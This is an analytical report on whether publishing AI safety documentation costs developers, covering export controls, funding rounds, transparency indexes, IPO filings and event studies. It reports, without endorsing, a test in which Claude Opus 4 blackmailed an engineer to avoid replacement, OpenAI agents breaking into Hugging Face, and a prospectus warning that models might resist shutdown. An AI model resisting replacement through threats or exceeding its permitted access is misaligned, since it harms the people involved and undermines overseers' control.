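The government was already worried about who could use Mythos. It had approved a list of 111 additional organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls over foreign access a couple of weeks before the Amazon report. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had cut off the South Korean company's access without any threat of export controls. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 launched.

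Officials complained most about how Anthropic had responded to them. One told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the first call included a 90-minute deadline but no technical details. If the officials' account is right, a quicker concession might have kept Fable 5 online, regardless of what Anthropic had published.

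An older dispute makes the motive harder to identify. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks and a White House official denied any link between this dispute and the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company. Any dislike may have come partly from Anthropic's public advocacy, since Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators.

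OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer could face restrictions without Anthropic's record of public warnings. OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6's abilities in private, and they asked for a limited release before the model or its system card was public. The comparison is imperfect because the request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, while the administration was still building its review process. Anthropic's warnings might have helped create the alarm that led to the request. If so, silence would not have protected a rival, and publishing would have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage to its rivals.

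The government's later policy could weaken the link further. It finalised a framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If the framework selects models by measured ability, developers will face the same review regardless of what they disclose. If officials can choose which models to review, companies that draw attention to themselves may still fare worse.

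The warnings also included a chief executive's essay and a campaign for regulation, which are not safety documentation and seem to have annoyed officials more than any table of test results did. Anthropic could have published the same system card with a much quieter public campaign. Saying nothing about Mythos Preview would have been harder, since dozens of companies were using the model and others were asking why they couldn't.

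The possible cost is still large enough to matter. Suppose publishing the evidence of hacking ability raised the chance of the order by 10 percentage points. That would add an expected 1.9 days offline, at a cost of about $28 million on the earlier assumptions. An increase of 50 points would add 9.5 days and cost about $140 million. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, given how much officials learned privately, but the public record isn't enough to confirm that.

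Fable 5's system card caused Anthropic trouble more directly. It disclosed safeguards that limited the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Researchers objected strongly, including safety experts who usually side with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that by 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible. The model stayed on sale, and customers learned about a restriction they would reasonably want to know about.

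### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It justified the change by arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful companies would set the pace and the world might be no safer.

That is a reasonable argument about safety, but it also shows that Anthropic expected a pause to be costly. A pause has no fixed end, and a company that keeps its promise could fall further behind each month. Even if the loss stayed at 10% of revenue from recent models, a month's delay would cost Anthropic about $0.45 billion at its third-quarter sales rate.

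The same revision of the policy introduced regular public risk reports, so Anthropic dropped the promise most likely to stop its work while agreeing to publish more. This suggests that it considered disclosure less of a burden than delay. The comparison has limits, because California's law already required large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic could still remove sensitive details from its reports but would have had no similar way to soften a pause.

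That August, OpenAI still had its largest training run on hold, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this could put the companies on different release schedules. The difference would come from their decisions about when training was safe enough to continue.

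## Funding raised by developers that publish more and less

Anthropic publishes more about safety than other frontier developers, and in November 2026 it sold shares in the largest stock market listing on record. xAI publishes much less, and its owner, SpaceX, set the previous record in June. A developer can therefore raise enormous sums with or without good safety documentation. It is much harder to tell whether publishing changed the terms, because investors care about many other things and there are only a handful of companies to compare.

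### Two measures of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then dispute their scores. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

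The average had been 58 in 2024, but the index became harder in 2025. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers scored four companies for the first time. Still, some companies did become less open. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it declined to. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to prepare their own report for the index fell from 74% to 30%. One that refused said its team was too busy. Companies had four weeks to prepare the report and could ask for two more, so a lack of staff time is a plausible reason for refusing, though it is also a convenient excuse.

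The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle, from 31 for Meta to 46 for Anthropic. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The index is less useful for studying funding because several of the companies that spend the most on AI scored within 15 points of each other.

Most of the indicators cover matters other than safety, such as training data, electricity use, the number of users and the cost of building the model. Ten cover the risks a company tested for and the safeguards it added during training. A broader count of safety indicators, which adds risk thresholds, monitoring after release, safeguards for customers and accountability, comes to 26. On the ten core indicators, OpenAI ties with Anthropic at seven points, although it is 11 points behind on the full index. Google scores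 higher than OpenAI on the full index but gets only three of the ten core points.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more relevant. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ten of them about information sharing. The information-sharing grade is a better measure of openness than the overall grade, which also reflects how well a company behaves.

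| Developer | Transparency Index 2025, out of 100 | Points on its ten core safety indicators | Safety Index 2026, information sharing | Safety Index 2026, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | B+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 41 | 3 | B− | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | B− | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | D− | F |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | D | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | D− | F |
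| xAI | 14 | 0 | D | F |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not scored | Not scored | D | D− |

The Safety Index depends more on judgement. Its reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also surveyed companies for extra information, but Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, a French company that came last overall, said the framework didn't suit how it develops models.

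Anthropic ranks first among the developers in the table on both indexes, and xAI ranks near the bottom, but the order of the companies in between differs. DeepSeek is one point above Meta on the Transparency Index but two grades below it on information sharing.

### The funding record

Anthropic raised money four times between March 2025 and May 2026, before listing in November. Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025) covers the March and September 2025 rounds, and the company itself announced the February 2026 round (Anthropic, 2026) and the May 2026 round (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for OpenAI's two rounds come from Peterson (2026), *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, which also collects the revenue figures for the private rounds. The table also shows the share of the company sold, which reflects the terms better than the amount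 raised does, and the valuation as a multiple of annualized recent revenue.

| Developer | Date | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | Valuation ÷ annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | Not known |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | At most 37 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | 27 |
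| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | At most 21 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 (listing) | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | 5.4% | About 22 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% | Not known |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% | 36 |

The November figure covers about 980 million shares at $83 each. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of them, so roughly $2 billion went to the founders and $79 billion to the company. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The revenue multiple for the listing is based on annual sales of about $67 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

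SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, but no one can say how much of that investors paid for xAI and its Grok models, because the shares also cover a rocket business and a satellite network. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts SpaceX's value at $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after it merged with xAI in February 2026.

Other developers raised far less. Safe Superintelligence, a research company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025. Mistral raised €1.7 billion at an €11.7 billion valuation that September. In China, Moonshot raised about $0.5 billion privately around the end of 2025, and Zhipu and MiniMax each raised roughly $0.6 billion by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

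Whether openness seems to help a developer raise money depends on the measure. Anthropic, the more open company, sold about 7% of itself in a typical round, half the share OpenAI sold, partly because OpenAI raised more money in each of its two rounds than Anthropic did in the nearest one. But investors paid more for OpenAI relative to its revenue, valuing it at 36 times annual revenue in March 2026 and Anthropic at no more than 21 times in May.

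Even the simplest comparison, total money raised, changed within a week. From March 2025 until its listing, Anthropic had raised $111.5 billion, against OpenAI's $162 billion. The listing and the private sales increased Anthropic's total to about $217 billion, without a matching improvement in its safety documentation that week.

Peterson gives several reasons to distrust the headline figures. Investors in private rounds often get extra protections with their shares, so multiplying the price they pay by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth. OpenAI's $122 billion was committed rather than received, and Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. Some investors also sell computing power to the developer and may accept a high valuation because they expect to earn the money back as suppliers. The revenue multiples may not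 be comparable, because developers may differ in whether they count sales through cloud partners in full or only after the partner's cut.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail finding

In May 2025 Anthropic published an alarming test result in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In a fictional scenario, the model worked as an assistant at a company and read emails indicating that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running, and in one version of the test it did so 84% of the time.

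Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation in September, almost four times as much as in its previous round and at three times the valuation. If investors punished candour, the damage should have been easiest to see in this case. Demand even seems to have grown while the finding was public. TechBriefly (2025) notes earlier reports that Anthropic was considering a round of $3 billion to $5 billion at a $170 billion valuation.

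The episode shows that a developer can disclose a frightening test result and still raise money. It doesn't show that disclosure was harmless, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without it. Anthropic reported that its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August, and growth on that scale could hide a substantial penalty for disclosure. Investors also learned of the test result at nearly the same time as the full launch in May of Claude Code, one of the company's most successful products. Within about three months, the programming tool's annualized revenue was more than $500 million.

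Suppose Anthropic would have been valued at $190 billion if it had kept the result private. It would then have sold 6.8% of the company to raise $13 billion, instead of 7.1%. If $190 billion was its true worth, the existing owners lost about $0.5 billion, which is hundreds of times the likely cost of writing the card. Whether or not this loss occurred, the public record would show the same valuation, three times that of the March round.

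Anthropic's figures are no better evidence of a funding penalty for publishing than of the opposite. Its revenue grew at least fivefold between January and August, while its valuation tripled between March and September. At a constant multiple of revenue, the company would have been worth more than $300 billion. But part of the revenue growth came before the March round, and investors normally pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger and has less room to grow.

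In the announcement of the round, Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, the firm that led it, said the investment reflected belief in the leaders' "values and their ability to shape the future of responsible AI". This is some evidence that a reputation for safety appeals to investors, but companies choose flattering quotations for their press releases and would not quote an investor who read the system card and decided not to invest. Interviews with investors who declined the round would be more informative.

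A security incident seems to have had a bigger effect on fundraising. OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but Sam Altman postponed the listing after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, WGCU reports. Investors can dismiss bad behaviour in a fictional office more easily than a real break-in, which can bring lawsuits. California sued OpenAI over this one in November. The incident caused the delay more than its publication did, since OpenAI could hardly have expected Hugging Face to keep it secret.

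### What else attracts investors

Revenue and capability explain much of the funding record. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to more than $47 billion, and its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. Capability also affects how much a developer has to publish. A model that can break into computer networks attracts customers and investors, but it also needs more tests and a longer system card. Long cards and high valuations would therefore appear together even if investors never read the cards.

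Some developers barely depend on outside investors because they have a rich parent company. Google DeepMind can draw on Alphabet, which planned to sell $80 billion of new shares to help pay for its AI expansion, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B*. Investors in Alphabet are mostly buying a share of a search and advertising business, so the share price is weak evidence of how they view Gemini's model cards. Some developers that publish much less also have a parent to fund them. SpaceX pays for xAI, and Wan and colleagues note that a Chinese hedge fund owns and finances DeepSeek. When a developer doesn't need to approach outside investors, a poor grade for information sharing can't deter them from funding it.

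A famous founder can raise money before there is anything to document. Safe Superintelligence reached a $32 billion valuation without a product, so it had no system card to publish and no customers to reassure. Anthropic's founders raised hundreds of millions of dollars soon after leaving OpenAI, long before Claude went on sale in 2023. Investors in both companies were presumably betting on the people. Anthropic's founders were also known for their concern about safety, so it is hard to tell how much their reputation helped them raise money and how much their openness did.

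Market conditions can move share prices more than a safety document plausibly could. SpaceX listed at $135 a share, rose above $200 and later fell as low as $108. To raise a given sum at the low, it would have had to sell almost twice as many shares as at the high. xAI's model cards are unlikely to have had much to do with that swing. Anthropic listed in much worse conditions. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that major US indexes fell to seven-month lows on its first day of trading. Differences between the two listings therefore partly reflect how the market changed between June and November.

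The general rise in AI valuations also makes it hard to see the effect of changes in openness. OpenAI's score on the Transparency Index fell from 49 to 35 between 2024 and 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, yet both companies raised money in 2025 at roughly double their previous valuations. Anthropic's valuation rose faster, and its score fell by only five points, nine fewer than OpenAI's. But that gap can hardly explain the difference in valuation growth, especially since the index had just changed most of its indicators.

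Documentation can be profitable for developers that sell to businesses. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and so wants evidence about them. IBM advertises its Granite models on this basis. But Amazon scored only 39 even though it also sells mainly to businesses, and one company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that serve businesses.

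Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by September 2025. If they chose Claude for its coding ability and then asked for safety documents, business sales caused both the publishing and the high valuation, and an analyst would want to compare developers with similar revenue. But if the documents helped win those customers, publishing made the company more valuable, and comparing developers with similar revenue would remove that benefit from the estimate.

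Finally, funding may lead to publication instead of the other way round. Anthropic said that its September 2025 and May 2026 rounds would both further its safety research. One percent of the September round would pay for 280 people for a year at $464,000 each, the rate implied by AVERI's budget. Anthropic's cards got much longer as its funding grew, which fits this explanation.

However, having money does not ensure that a developer documents its models thoroughly. Meta is far richer than Anthropic was in 2025, yet its card for Llama 4 was about 15 pages long, and Meta got one of the ten core safety points. Two small companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66 on the full index. Wan and colleagues conclude from such gaps that transparency mostly reflects how much a company prioritizes it. That seems right, and it means that a developer's wealth limits how much it can document, but the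 developer has a lot of choice within that limit.

### How little four developers can prove

Even without these complications, the sample is too small. Suppose four developers are ranked by openness and then by valuation. The second ranking has 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), all equally likely if openness and valuation are unrelated. The two rankings would then match perfectly one time in 24 and be exactly reversed one time in 24. A researcher who didn't know in advance whether openness helps or hurts would find either result equally striking, so the probability of getting such a result by chance is 2/24, or 8.3%. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5% before they treat a pattern as more than chance, and no ranking of four developers can meet that standard.

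Ranking developers by information sharing can give the same order as ranking them by valuation: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. In private funding rounds, Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion, OpenAI $852 billion and Mistral €11.7 billion. xAI has had no separate valuation since its merger with SpaceX, but even if it accounted for all of SpaceX's rise from $800 billion to $1.25 trillion, it would be worth $450 billion and rank third.

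That result depends on choices other analysts could reasonably make differently. The table shows agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same, −1 when they are reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure of openness | Value used for xAI | Rank correlation | Probability of a result at least this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing grade | At most $450 billion | 1.0 | 8.3% |
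| Transparency Index score | At most $450 billion | 0.8 | 33% |
| Information-sharing grade | $1.25 trillion, for all of SpaceX | 0.4 | 75% |

The match does not hold in the second row because Mistral scored four points more than xAI on the Transparency Index. The order also depends on the date. OpenAI was negotiating a round in October 2026 at a valuation of about $1.43 trillion. If that round had closed before Anthropic's listing, OpenAI would have been ahead of Anthropic for a few weeks.

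An analyst who tries several of the many defensible measures will often find a perfect match. Three measures of openness and three of funding give nine comparisons. If these were independent, the probability of at least one perfect match or reversal by chance would be 54%. The true figure is lower because the measures overlap, but it is still well above the 8.3% for a single comparison.

With a fifth developer, the probability of a perfect match or reversal by chance would fall to 2/120, or 1.7%. The obvious candidate, Safe Superintelligence, would rank last for openness because it had no model to document. But its $32 billion valuation was higher than Mistral's, so the match would no longer be perfect, and the probability of a match or reversal at least that close would be 8.3% again. Even with fifty companies, confounders could produce a strong link between openness and valuation when publishing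 had no effect on what investors paid.

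## Evidence from prospectuses, share prices and experiments

Statements that companies make under legal liability and share price movements in the days after an announcement are more useful than comparisons of a few developers' valuations, which can't show how publishing affects any one developer. Researchers have also run a few experiments on documentation, though on much smaller projects than frontier models.

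### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a US company publishes before listing its shares. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so it deserves more trust than a press release, but it is also a sales document.

The benefits Anthropic claimed for safety were vague. It told investors that frontier companies must invest in safety, and it courts business customers by stressing its caution, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an earlier draft that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. But in the same draft, Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear and did not disclose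 how much it spends on safety research, so investors could not compare the cost with the benefit.

Anthropic was more definite about what it could lose by falling behind. It said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Safety work also competes with chips and staff for limited funds. According to thezvi, Anthropic argued that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its research, and it made clear that it would not slow down alone. This supports the view that a late launch is expensive, but it doesn't show that writing a system card delays a launch.

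thezvi also thinks Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. That is one commentator's reading, but the incentive is real, since people buying shares want a return. The filing may therefore understate the delays Anthropic would accept.

Anthropic also warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could provoke political retaliation. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect staff. Anthropic had already lost 19 days of sales to export controls, so investors had good reason to take the warning seriously. But the warning concerned the company's opinions and its executives' statements, not its safety documents.

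Anthropic also said in the filing that it might discover a model's new abilities only after release and then have "to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. This risk gives the company a commercial reason to test more before launch, which would reduce the risk even if the results stayed private.

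The filing also shows that a listed developer has less freedom to withhold bad news. Anthropic warned investors that its models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail, which it had first reported in Claude Opus 4's system card. US law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A test result alarming enough to lower the share price could easily meet that standard. Publishing the result in a system card should then have less effect on the share price, because investors would learn of the problem anyway. The card would still add some information, since it gave a precise rate for blackmail, which a prospectus can mention in general terms.

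### Why a list of risks doesn't measure them

Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%, and about 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's, or 14%. Anthropic's September draft had about 80 pages of risk factors out of 261, or 31%, so the number of pages later rose while the share fell. Neither that change nor the difference between the two companies is strong evidence of how open they were.

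Companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company can be sued for leaving out an important risk but loses little by listing one that never materialises, so its lawyers have good reason to include almost anything plausible. Typical entries warn that something "could" harm the business, without giving a probability or a sum of money. Investors can infer from Anthropic's warning about political retaliation that the company thought the risk worth mentioning, but not whether the expected loss is $10 million or $10 billion.

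Such warnings can become less informative over time, as happened in cybersecurity. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that companies that disclosed cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to mention cyber risks whatever their exposure. The same may be happening with AI, as the share of S&P 500 companies naming it as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

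Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these warnings match real harm. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that provided or used such systems. For the 1,901 incidents where they could compare the company's filings from before and after, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk, using a standard list of 24 types. Two Claude models did most of the coding, and the main one agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

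In half of the cases, the company never disclosed the relevant type of risk. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, and in 5.2% only afterwards. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk when somebody can make them pay for the harm.

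If they are right, a prospectus is a sensible place to look for a large cost of publishing safety documents, because the company itself would bear that cost. A small cost could easily be missing from the prospectus. Amazon and Apple had rarely disclosed the relevant risk before an incident, and the researchers suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. A three-day launch delay that costs Anthropic $44 million, about 0.3% of its revenue in one quarter, may also be too small to matter to investors.

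The matching was also generous, since a general warning about AI errors could count as disclosure of a specific failure. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its filing in a way that referred to the product or harm involved, so a customer who wants to know how a particular model fails would still need a system card.

The study includes only developers that file with the US regulator, so it mostly covers large technology companies. OpenAI was left out because it was private, although it was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Anthropic's listing should make it possible to include the company in later versions.

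Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors could be rewarding candour, but the share price may also have already fallen to reflect the disclosed risk. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion without a 10% chance of an incident that would cost it $5 billion. Investors who know about the risk value the company at $99.5 billion, so the incident cuts its value by about 4.5%, to $95 billion. If investors don't know about the risk, the incident cuts the company's value by 5%, from $100 billion to $95 billion. Disclosure makes the later fall smaller in this example only because part of the loss came earlier. It would save shareholders money only if surprised investors overreact, or if the warning led the company to prevent some incidents.

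### How an event study works

An event study is a test of whether a price moved unusually in a short window around an announcement. The researcher first finds the day when investors learned the news, then uses earlier trading, often several months of it, to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here *a* is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and *b* is how strongly it responds when the market does. The researcher then subtracts this expected return from what actually happened:

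abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In an invented example, *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5. On the day a developer publishes a safety report, the market falls by 1% and the developer's shares fall by 4%. The shares would normally have fallen by 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%.

The last step is to compare that figure with ordinary daily noise. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a fall of 2.5 points is unremarkable. A single event would need an abnormal return of about 5.9 points in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging over 25 reports cancels out some of the noise and lowers that threshold to about 1.2 points.

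That is still a lot of money for a large developer. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so 1.2% is $18 billion. An event study could find no reaction to 25 of its reports even if each one had reduced the company's value by several billion dollars. To detect a loss of $44 million per report, a researcher would need about four million reports. Event studies could detect a panic among investors, but not the ordinary cost of documentation at a company this large.

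### The launch of Kimi K3

Private developers have no listed shares, but traders can bet on the value of some of them through pre-IPO futures, contracts that trade before a company lists. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, uses these futures to study Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It compares closing prices on 15 and 17 July. The table also shows how each price moved relative to the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies.

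| | Price change | Change relative to the Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic futures | −1.8% | +1.3 points |
| OpenAI futures | −5.0% | −1.9 points |
| Alphabet shares | −6.5% | −3.4 points |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.1% | 0 |

Anthropic's futures fell, but by less than the index did, so subtracting the index's change turns the apparent effect from negative to positive. This adjustment is crude because it assumes that the futures normally move one for one with technology shares, but it shows how easily the result can change. Taboga made no such adjustment and warns against treating the raw changes as effects of the launch. The window also overlapped with company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran.

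The futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may have few buyers and sellers, so a modest order could move the price. They still make event studies possible for developers that haven't listed their shares. But this event was a competitor's product launch, so it provides no evidence about how investors react to safety documents.

Competition seems to have mattered most for companies that depend on selling models. Shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, lost little. A shock to one product is easier to see in the shares of a company that sells little else, so Anthropic is a better subject for a future study than Google or xAI's parent company.

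Taboga's other case shows that the choice of window matters. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model. Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors reconsidered how many chips AI would need. Readers of a 300-page system card may also need several days to find the important parts. A longer window would capture a slow reaction but also more unrelated news.

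For a rough sense of scale, thezvi estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news that its revenue growth over the third quarter had slowed to 45%. In the invented example above, even a reaction of that size to a single event would be indistinguishable from noise.

Debt prices also provide evidence, and they measure the cost of capital more directly. Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its junior debt seemed to be trading at a yield of around 8.5%, according to thezvi, who thought this fair compared with other bonds. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's openness doesn't carry a large penalty, because lenders would have demanded a visibly higher rate if it did. It can't rule out a small penalty. A proper test would compare the yield just before and after an important safety report.

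### Why system cards are hard to test

Most system cards come out on the same day as the product, so investors react to both at once:

price change = effect of the product + effect of the card + effect of other news

When a developer releases a product and its safety documentation on the same day, the change in its share price reflects their combined effect. If the shares rise by 3%, the product might have added 3% and the documentation nothing, or the product might have added 5% and the documentation taken away 2%. Comparing many launches wouldn't separate the two effects, because developers tend to write longer documentation for more capable models, which excite investors more.

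Model cards published after launch avoid the overlap with the release, but their effect on share prices is still hard to isolate. xAI published the Grok 4.5 card on 14 July 2026, six days after launch, when SpaceX had been listed for about a month. A researcher could check SpaceX's share price on that day, but it also reflects the rocket and satellite businesses, and any window longer than two days would include the release of Kimi K3. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days late, but the model was a small part of Alphabet's value. Anthropic's periodic risk reports are the most promising events to study because its shares now trade publicly and the reports don't depend on a launch.

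Investors know that Anthropic publishes a card with every major model. If they thought this habit reduced the company's value by 1%, the share price would already be 1% lower, and it would move on the day a card came out only if the contents were better or worse than expected. An event study of routine cards therefore measures surprises in the test results. To measure the effect of publishing itself, a researcher would need an unexpected change in how much a company publishes.

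A fall in share price after a bad test result would also overstate the cost of publishing it. If a model is prone to helping hackers, the developer may later lose customers or face lawsuits even if it keeps the result private. The cost of publishing is only the part of the loss that the developer would have avoided by withholding the result.

### Whether investors demand a higher return for AI risk

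*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses returns over many years to test whether investors earn more from shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. In theory, a danger to one company shouldn't raise the return investors demand, because they can avoid it by owning shares in many others. It can still reduce the company's value by lowering its expected profits. Only a risk that affects many companies at once should make capital more expensive.

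Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025, used a statistical model to group them into topics, and matched the topics to seven areas of risk. Four of those areas had enough news for a daily measure. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each measure and compared the later returns of the most and least responsive companies.

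Only the measure labelled "misinformation" was reliably linked to returns. After adjustment for standard market factors, the shares that rose most when this measure increased returned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month (about 6% to 7% a year) than the shares that rose least or fell most. The result held in all 30 versions of a second test, which used different periods and adjustments.

The label is misleading, because the biggest peaks in the measure came from news about AI policy, including the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that policy is becoming clearer. On this view, investors demand a higher return from companies that do badly when policy is uncertain. Those companies also tend to invest heavily, as a frontier developer would.

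This hints that predictable rules could make capital cheaper. However, Shen arrived at the policy interpretation after studying the peaks, and more news coverage doesn't always mean clearer rules. A burst of articles about a contested bill could mean the rules have become less clear.

Shen's study does not show whether publishing safety documents affects the capital a developer can raise. Of the seven areas Shen studied, the safety and failures of AI systems was the closest match to the contents of a system card. Shen could not create a usable news measure for that area, so the study could not test whether investors demand a higher return for this kind of risk. Shen also measured sensitivity to news, which may have little to do with how much a company publishes about its own models.

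### The model-card experiment

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who publishes. The Hugging Face study by Liang and colleagues is the experiment closest to this question. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of models that received detailed cards and by only 2.2% in a larger batch.

The overall result depends on how the two batches are combined. Giving every model equal weight produces an average rise of about 12%. But the smaller batch's confidence interval was about five times as wide as the larger batch's, and weighting each batch by its precision reduces the average to about 3%, close to the 2.4% rise in the larger batch's comparison group. The second method assumes that the true effect was the same in both batches, which may be wrong, but the choice of method changes the average so much that quoting the 29% on its own would be misleading.

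The researchers also seem to have become more cautious. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), omits the experiment from its abstract and reports a "moderate effect" in the supplementary figures. Two of the researchers worked for Hugging Face, which would benefit from better cards on its platform, but that is no reason to doubt the download counts.

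In the wider survey behind the experiment, only 44% of the models on the platform had cards, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Simple comparisons like these are unreliable because, although a good card may attract users, developers also have more reason to write one for a popular model.

These cards also differed greatly from a frontier developer's safety report. The experimental cards averaged about 600 words, and a Hugging Face employee wrote them, so the models' developers didn't have to spend any time on them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards on the platform. More than 90% described a model's design and performance measures, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how to understand what happens inside the model.

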